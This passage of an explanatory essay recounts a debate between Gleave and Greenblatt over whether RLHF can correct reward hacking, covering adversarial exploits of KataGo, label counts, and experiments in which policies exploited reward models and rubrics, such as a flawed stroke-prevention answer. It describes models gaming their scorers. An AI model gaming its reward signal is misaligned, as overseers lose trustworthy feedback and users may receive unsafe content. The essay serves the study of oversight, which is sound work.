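Gleave's best example was Go. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes how he and his colleagues trained an adversary that beat a superhuman version of the program KataGo in 94 of 100 games. It first won by tricking KataGo into ending games early. After the researchers blocked this by hand, they trained the adversary further and it learned to exploit a second weakness, KataGo's misjudgment of large circular groups of stones. KataGo's lead developer and the researchers both tried to remove this weakness, but neither had succeeded when the post appeared.

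Greenblatt replied in the comments that he was sceptical that such weaknesses cause serious trouble for RLHF, which he called "already very fault tolerant". He argued that when the policy finds an exploit, people mark down the resulting responses, and the new labels correct the reward model. A reward model that is easy to fool needs new labels more often, so he saw robustness mainly as a matter of sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each label. Given the commercial incentive to improve sample efficiency, he saw no reason for it to become a serious obstacle.

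The reward model only has to be accurate on the kinds of response the current policy writes, and he did not expect it to become robust everywhere. Each new batch of labels allows a little more optimisation. This weakens the comparison with Go, where the adversary could steer play into positions that rarely occur in games between people. A policy has less freedom to move towards similarly unusual responses when people keep checking its outputs.

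Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF. He wrote that, at worst, the policy would switch from one exploit to another, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous", and that in practice the process would probably work with enough human data. But he thought the number of labels could be a very big problem. A reward model might, for instance, overrate any combination of 20 verbal tricks. Twenty corrections are enough if each one carries over to every response with the same trick, but labellers may have to make more than a million (2²⁰) if correcting one combination doesn't change the model's scores for the others. Gleave feared that some tasks would be closer to the million-correction case, and that companies would then train on cheaper and less reliable measures.

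The later experiments fall between these extremes, with corrections carrying over to some new cases but not all. In Adv-RM, about 1,000 automatically chosen examples were enough to make optimisation useful for two to three times as long. But Tamber and colleagues' repaired model was almost as vulnerable as before to word swaps it had not been trained on.

Greenblatt's argument also depends on people recognising the fault. Anyone can recognise gibberish, but some errors take expertise to spot. One of Dai and colleagues' tasks was about preventing strokes in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric failed to penalise an answer that gave the patient one risk point for age instead of two and recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without enough information to justify it. The policy's reward on this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48 after the repair. A cardiologist could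 have caught both errors, but an ordinary labeller would probably have approved the answer, and more labels from such labellers would have reinforced the mistake. About a third of the 12,147 exploits in the study contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised.

Gleave made the same objection about tasks too complex for people to judge. Greenblatt thought his argument extended to methods in which AI systems help people judge. Gleave granted that a scorer might learn to abstain on suspicious responses and pass them on for closer study. This could be easier than making the scorer robust, but the scorer must still detect that something is wrong, which Liu and colleagues' gold judge failed to do even after a warning.

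Finally, the correction has to come before any lasting harm. This is usually easy while a chatbot is still in training, but harder after release. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, but its next model had already learned the habit from contaminated data. An agent that deletes files or sends money can do damage that later labels won't undo. In the extreme case, Yudkowsky's molecular smileys, the labels would come too late even if the scorer needed only a few.
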